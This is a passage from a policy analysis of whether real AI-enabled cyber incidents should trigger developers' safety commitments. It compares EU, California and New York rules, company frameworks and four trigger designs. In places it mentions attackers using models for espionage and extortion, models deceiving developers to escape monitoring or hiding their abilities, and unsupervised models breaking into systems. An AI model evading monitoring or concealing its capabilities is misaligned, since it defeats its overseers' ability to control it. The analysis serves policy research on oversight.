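Jackson and colleagues suggest counting an expert's opinion as a number of observations, with a larger number for greater confidence. This lets analysts combine opinions with incident data, but it does not correct for biased data. Suppose experts estimate a 7% chance of success and analysts give this the weight of 100 attempts. Investigators then record 50 real attempts, 10 of them successful. The combined estimate is 17/150, or 11.3%. If the investigators missed another 100 attempts that all failed, the estimate should have been 17/250, or 6.8%. In the first invented example, these two estimates would put the harm attributable to AI at $177 million and $86 million.

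Jackson and colleagues recommend combining varied sources, partly because security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. This helps if the sources have different biases, but less if they all tend to miss failed attacks.

Incident records can also miss rare, very large losses. Suppose that one success in a thousand in the invented example costs $1 billion instead of $1 million. The average harm per success roughly doubles, and so does the harm attributable to AI, to about $180 million. But with 140 successes a year, there is about an even chance that no such loss will occur in five years, so analysts who relied on records from that period could easily miss half of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

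Anterola and colleagues include extreme attacks, but they invented the frequencies. Their figures imply that, even without AI, about 1.2 attacks a year would succeed and cause $10 billion of damage each. Attacks of that size would be hard to miss, so historians of cybercrime could check the assumption fairly easily.

A figure such as $67.90 billion also implies far more precision than the estimate has. Uncertainty about worldwide damage alone gives a range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and the $164 billion total that includes improved existing attacks is above that range. Anterola and colleagues published single figures and did not run the simulation that Murray and colleagues recommend, leaving it for later work. A simulation would represent the uncertainty better, but only the uncertainty that the experts recognised.

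The researchers' main reply is that vague words hide the same uncertainty. Two people can agree that a model gives "significant" help while one expects 5% more attacks and the other expects five times as many. Once they write down numbers, they can find which input they disagree on and look for evidence about it. This is a good reason to build the models, but not to let their totals decide whether a company may release an AI system.

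Researchers can also improve numerical estimates that turn out to be wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network that contained only earlier data would have predicted the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025. In one scenario, SaferAI predicts that each ransomware group will make substantially more attempts once AI can reliably complete every task in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track attackers to notice. But the increase would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability, because AI models and attackers' behaviour are changing at the same time.

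## Whether real incidents should trigger safety commitments

Developers use evidence of misuse mainly to design safeguards, and no developer is known to have changed a model's cyber rating because of an incident. An incident trigger is a rule that requires a developer to take a predetermined step after a real-world incident, and that step could be changing the rating. Laws and company policies already contain several incident triggers, but they usually require the developer to report the incident or reassess the risks, and none automatically raises a model's rating.

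### What incidents already oblige developers to do

The most detailed rules are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is an optional way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models.

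A developer that follows the Code must report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office within days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days if the model led, even indirectly, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks. Its final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyse the causes, including any safeguards that failed.

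The Code also requires developers to reassess risk. Before releasing a model, a developer must explain to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. If it has good reason to think that something has materially undermined this explanation, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update its report. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the developer's own model or a similar one. The developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time".

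The Code's duty to add safeguards is less direct. Developers must address serious incidents "as appropriate". If they conclude that a model's risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must restrict or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. An incident can therefore lead to stronger safeguards only through the developer's judgement.

California's SB 53 mainly requires reporting. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't require them to reassess the model or strengthen its safeguards. Large developers must publish a framework covering how they respond to such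 incidents, but they choose the response.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, has a shorter deadline. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, developers have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the deadline as an additional protection. The starting point may matter as much as the number of hours, because a developer in California could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident while it is still investigating. However, New York's law has a narrower reach because it applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

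California and New York both require large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a company that wrote an incident trigger into its framework would make that trigger legally enforceable. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) put California's maximum at $1 million per violation in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. These fines are small for the companies covered, which have more than $500 million in revenue, but they still give a company some reason to leave triggers out of its framework or word them loosely.

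OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with such laws. Its risk assessments draw on investigations of serious incidents, as well as tests, outside research and monitoring of released models. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold. For models that the EU rules cover, a serious incident can lead OpenAI to reassess the risks and update its report to the AI Office. OpenAI also reviews the framework at least once a year, and considers incidents elsewhere in the industry when it does. Nothing in the framework automatically moves a model to a higher cyber tier.

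Misuse incidents don't trigger any commitments under Anthropic's main policy. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must publish an extra analysis between reports if it deploys a significantly more capable model, but not if someone misuses an existing one.

| Rule | Report the incident | Reassess the risk | Add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, if the incident undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | If the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
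| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| OpenAI's governance framework | As the law requires | Yes, for models under the EU rules | If OpenAI finds the remaining risk too high |
| Anthropic's main policy | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

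### Whether any reported campaign would qualify

California and New York set a very high threshold for harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. For a cyberattack to count, a model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If such harm happens, it is a critical safety incident. The term also covers theft or loss of control of a model if it leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

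None of the campaigns that Anthropic, Google and Amazon described is known to have reached this level. In the extortion case of August 2025, a demand of $500,000 to each of the 17 organisations would have totalled $8.5 million. Victims also lose money in other ways, but losses would have had to average about $59 million per organisation to reach $1 billion.

The theft of data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider may have come closer. It was arguably a single incident, so an average loss of $5 million per customer would be enough. Nobody has published the losses. The attackers in this group of cases remained heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results, so the condition about human oversight would probably exclude the theft even if the losses were large enough.

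Losses from espionage are harder to value. A company still has its designs after a spy copies them, but the copy may be worth a great deal to a competitor. Anthropic did not say what most victims of the November 2025 campaign lost. But the campaign would not have met the oversight condition whatever the stolen data were worth, because the operators approved several important steps.

This condition excludes some of the most dangerous uses of AI. Even a theft of several billion dollars would not count if skilled criminals had closely directed the model, although their involvement might be why it succeeded. OpenAI's governance framework uses nearly the same levels of harm without the condition, so it covers more cases than the laws require. No human directed the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion.

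The EU's reporting rules apply to much smaller incidents, since one serious breach can be enough. The November 2025 campaign and several of the September 2026 cases would probably qualify if they also met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which the Code adopts. A trigger set at the level of a serious breach could therefore work as a warning, while one set at $1 billion in harm is a response to a disaster.

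### Four possible designs

Under the loosest design, which OpenAI and Google use now, an incident is one input to the developer's judgement. The developer can give a poorly documented case little weight, but outsiders can't tell whether a well-documented one had any influence. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. They found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its commitments.

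A forced reassessment requires the developer to reach a conclusion and record its reasons, but doesn't dictate the conclusion. The EU Code takes this approach and sets no fixed deadline in most cases. The exception is for developers that skip some checks on a new model because it is no riskier than an older "safe reference model". A serious incident could make the older model lose that status, and the developer would then have six months to find another reference model or complete the checks. Six months is a long time in this field, since OpenAI went from its first High rating to its first Critical one in about seven months.

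The Code also lets developers set their own triggers. In each report to the AI Office, a developer must list foreseeable conditions under which its argument that the risk is acceptable would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one occurs. A company could list a confirmed intrusion that its model mostly carried out. OpenAI says it documents such conditions, but its framework doesn't list them, so the public can't see whether any concern misuse.

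A third possibility is to shift the burden of proof. After a qualifying incident, the developer would have to treat the model as having reached the next capability threshold unless it could show otherwise. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model is above a threshold at 5%, and an incident is three times as likely if the model is above it. After an incident, the chance rises to about 14%. This would raise the model's rating under a rule that requires the developer to show that the chance is below 10%, but not under a rule that raises the rating only when the model is probably above the threshold.

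Some of the laws and policies above contain parts of this design, but none contains all of it. OpenAI treats a model as above a threshold when it can't rule that out. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require a positive argument that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. Both rules put the burden of proof on the developer from the start, but neither increases it after an incident.

The strictest design would raise the rating automatically. These laws and policies do not include it either, and possibly nobody has proposed it in print. Anthropic's experience with an automatic rule based on tests is discouraging. The company had planned to apply stronger safeguards to any model that reached a set level of ability to replicate and adapt by itself. In October 2024 it replaced this rule with a checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that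 that level of ability did not require those safeguards.

### The case for triggers

Incidents can help developers improve their tests. The EU Code requires testers to at least match the effort that relevant attackers put into drawing out a model's abilities. A developer can't do that without studying attackers, so each well-documented campaign should raise the standard for the next round of tests. The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar past assessments were, so the margin should grow if a campaign shows that earlier tests missed something.

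An incident can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. If someone carried out a severe attack with a model that OpenAI had kept below High because it failed one of three required tests, the attack would undermine the company's reason for that rating. Repeating the test would not reveal the error. A formal trigger would require someone to check the company's reasoning while the model was still in use.

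Incidents are better evidence about failed safeguards than about capability. Stelling and colleagues point out that attackers' methods can change enough to require new protections even if a model's capabilities stay the same. An incident could therefore trigger a requirement that the developer repair the failed safeguard by a deadline, without the developer having to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. This is easier to justify than automatically changing the model's rating, because it requires no conclusion about what the model could do alone.

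An advance commitment also reduces the temptation to explain an incident away. A company that has just found serious misuse of a profitable model has an interest in deciding that its existing safeguards are good enough. That judgment may be right, but a rule would at least require the company to give reasons for it.

### Objections and replies

#### Incidents come after the harm

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why learning from accidents, which made industries such as aviation safer, may not be enough for AI. Some harms could be global or irreversible, so a developer that waits for a catastrophe before acting would act too late. Capabilities may also improve faster than safeguards, AI systems might hide what they can do, and competition could push companies to put speed before safety.

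This argument is strong against relying only on incidents, but weaker against using them alongside tests. Most reported AI-enabled intrusions caused limited harm, and similar attacks are likely to follow, so a quick response can still protect many people. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly recommends rapid response and containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, and thresholds and tests before release where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse.

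Counting near misses would provide warnings before anyone is harmed. For example, Google reported a zero-day exploit in May 2026 that criminals had planned to use against many targets, and no victims are known. But the model that helped write it is unknown, so a rule that covered only a developer's own models would have applied to nobody. The EU Code avoids this problem by including similar models.

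Near misses are also so common that a rule must specify which ones count. Anthropic's study covers 832 banned accounts, an average of 16 a week, which is too many to repeat a full risk assessment for each. In Verizon's version of the data, fewer than one account a month had a High or Critical rating. A trigger limited to those accounts would be manageable, but it would depend on a score that the developer calculates itself.

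Most governments are not ready to collect incident reports. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

#### They say little about an unreleased model

Outsiders cannot misuse a model before its developer releases it, so incidents cannot replace pre-release tests. But if attackers used an earlier model for most of an intrusion, a more capable successor could probably do at least as much in the same scaffold. The developer would then need to show that the successor's safeguards would stop attackers from using it this way.

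This reasoning also applies to other companies' models, if they are similar enough. The Code defines a similar model as one that a developer assumes, from the information available to it, to have materially similar capabilities and behaviour. Companies can easily dispute whether two models are similar, because they use different tests and keep many results private. A common test would help if it showed which models are close enough for an incident with one to raise questions about the others, even if it did not predict real attacks accurately.

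#### Attribution is uncertain

Investigators may be wrong about who carried out an attack, which model the attackers used or how much it contributed. The attackers' identity often matters least, because a campaign provides much the same evidence about Claude's abilities whether they worked for a government or for themselves. Their skill does affect how much of the success was due to the model. The model's contribution matters more, but outsiders usually have only the developer's account of it.

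The best reply is independent verification. The Code requires developers to describe the evidence of their model's involvement and to analyse the causes, but it doesn't require an outside investigator to examine the original records. A developer could let an investigator examine them in confidence, which would protect victims and keep attackers' methods private while giving the public more than the company's own account.

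The amount of evidence required can also depend on the action it would trigger. Reasonable suspicion is enough for a report, because a mistaken report does little harm. A reassessment should require evidence that the model contributed materially to the incident. Raising a rating should require more evidence, partly because the resulting restrictions also affect defenders.

#### The same ability may be available elsewhere

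If attackers could do the same thing with a free model, restricting one company's product may only make them switch. California's law reflects only a narrower version of this argument. It excludes risks from information a model provides if the public could get that information in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a website. Its availability from a free model would not count. Anthropic makes a related argument about the whole industry, warning that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

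A developer that relies on this objection should have to support it with evidence. The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 cases kept using Claude for long periods despite the risk of a ban, which suggests they did not think the alternatives were as good. If every company can point to its competitors, none has to act. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards decline. Applying an incident to similar models would make switching less useful, but it would not help with models that attackers have already downloaded.

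### The incentive to look away

Triggers could also penalize the developers that look hardest for misuse. Suppose attackers run 20 serious campaigns a year on each of two companies' models, and one company detects 16 while the other detects two. If five detected campaigns trigger stronger safeguards, only the more careful company has to act. Its competitor looks safer and has a reason not to improve its monitoring.

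The existing laws have a mild version of this problem, because a developer must report an incident only after discovering it or learning enough about it. Reporting is a relatively small burden, so developers probably have only a weak incentive to avoid finding incidents. That incentive would be much stronger if each discovery could force a company to restrict its most profitable model.

One remedy is to require developers to look for incidents. The EU Code requires them to monitor released models and to check outside sources, including police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. California and New York also let members of the public report incidents, so a developer can't avoid attention by not investigating. Regulators could go further and test each company's monitoring with simulated attackers. A company would then get credit for having few reported incidents only if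 its monitoring would probably have caught more had they occurred.

Confidentiality is another remedy. Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws, and California will publish only anonymised, combined information, in annual reports due from January 2027. This makes it safer for companies to report but stops outside researchers from checking their accounts. Security researchers made the same complaint about Anthropic's private sharing of technical indicators in 2025.

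The EU Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm act legal, compares this with the EU's data-breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to penalties, but adds that whether the principle will hold in practice remains to be seen. Even if regulators respect it, customers and journalists may still treat a report as an admission.

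If an incident triggered commitments for every similar model, the company that disclosed it would not be the only one to face new duties. But a company with strong safeguards would then have an incentive to exaggerate an incident to burden competitors with weaker safeguards. Critics already suspected Anthropic of exaggerating for commercial or political reasons, even though its reports imposed no duties on anyone. If one company's report could bind others, independent verification would be essential.

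### The November 2025 campaign under each design

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November. If it already knew in September that the attackers had seriously breached at least one organisation, the EU Code's five-day rule would have required it to send the AI Office a first report in about the third week of that month. California's governor had not yet signed SB 53, and the campaign would not have met the bill's definition of a reportable incident anyway.

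The table applies each design to the campaign. The 30-day deadline and the lower automatic trigger are invented for this comparison.

| Design | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on developers of similar models |
|---|---|---|
| One input to judgement | Consider the campaign | Consider it after publication |
| Reassessment within 30 days | Record a conclusion by mid-October | Record a conclusion by mid-December |
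| Shifted burden of proof | Show that Claude was below a cyber threshold, or strengthen its safeguards | The same, after publication |
| Automatic change at $1 billion or 50 deaths | None | None |
| Automatic change after confirmed intrusions in which AI did most of the work | Raise Claude's rating | Raise their models' ratings |

If the campaign had been treated as one input to judgement, it might have changed nothing that outsiders could see. That is close to what happened, since OpenAI did not name the campaign as a reason when it first applied its High rating in February 2026.

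In December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and kept it below High because the model was not consistent enough. A 30-day reassessment would have been a useful test of that reasoning. The espionage group had just used a model that often reported false findings to break into several organisations, and it succeeded because people checked the model's work. OpenAI could reasonably have replied that the campaign had not caused severe harm, which was what its rule concerned, but it would still have had to explain why inconsistency ruled out such harm when attackers could correct the mistakes.

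Shifting the burden of proof to developers would have had a larger effect. OpenAI's High threshold covers whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and Anthropic did not describe the victims' defences. That missing information favours the developer if a regulator has to prove that a model has reached the threshold, but counts against the developer if it has to prove that the model has not. Developers of similar models might then have applied High safeguards from mid-November, twelve weeks before OpenAI first did so. Some would have restricted models that were well below the threshold.

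Even the strictest trigger needs a threshold to act on. Anthropic had the best evidence of misuse, but it had never finished defining a cyber threshold, so it had no cyber rating to raise. In version 2.2 of its policy, which was in force at the time and is quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that the ability to automate sophisticated destructive attacks could pose serious risks, but that the threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026.

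The lower automatic trigger would also have depended on Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which nobody outside the company is known to have checked. Requiring verification first might have delayed any change in ratings for months, while accepting the estimate would have changed the ratings of several companies' models based on one unverified figure.

The 30-day reassessment is easier to defend on the evidence from 2025. It would have required developers to examine their assumptions without treating a disputed percentage as fact, and a mistaken trigger would only have led to an unnecessary assessment. But it would still have depended on disclosure, because the deadline for Anthropic's competitors would never have started if Anthropic had kept the campaign to itself. Stricter consequences for Anthropic's own models would have given it more reason to stay silent.
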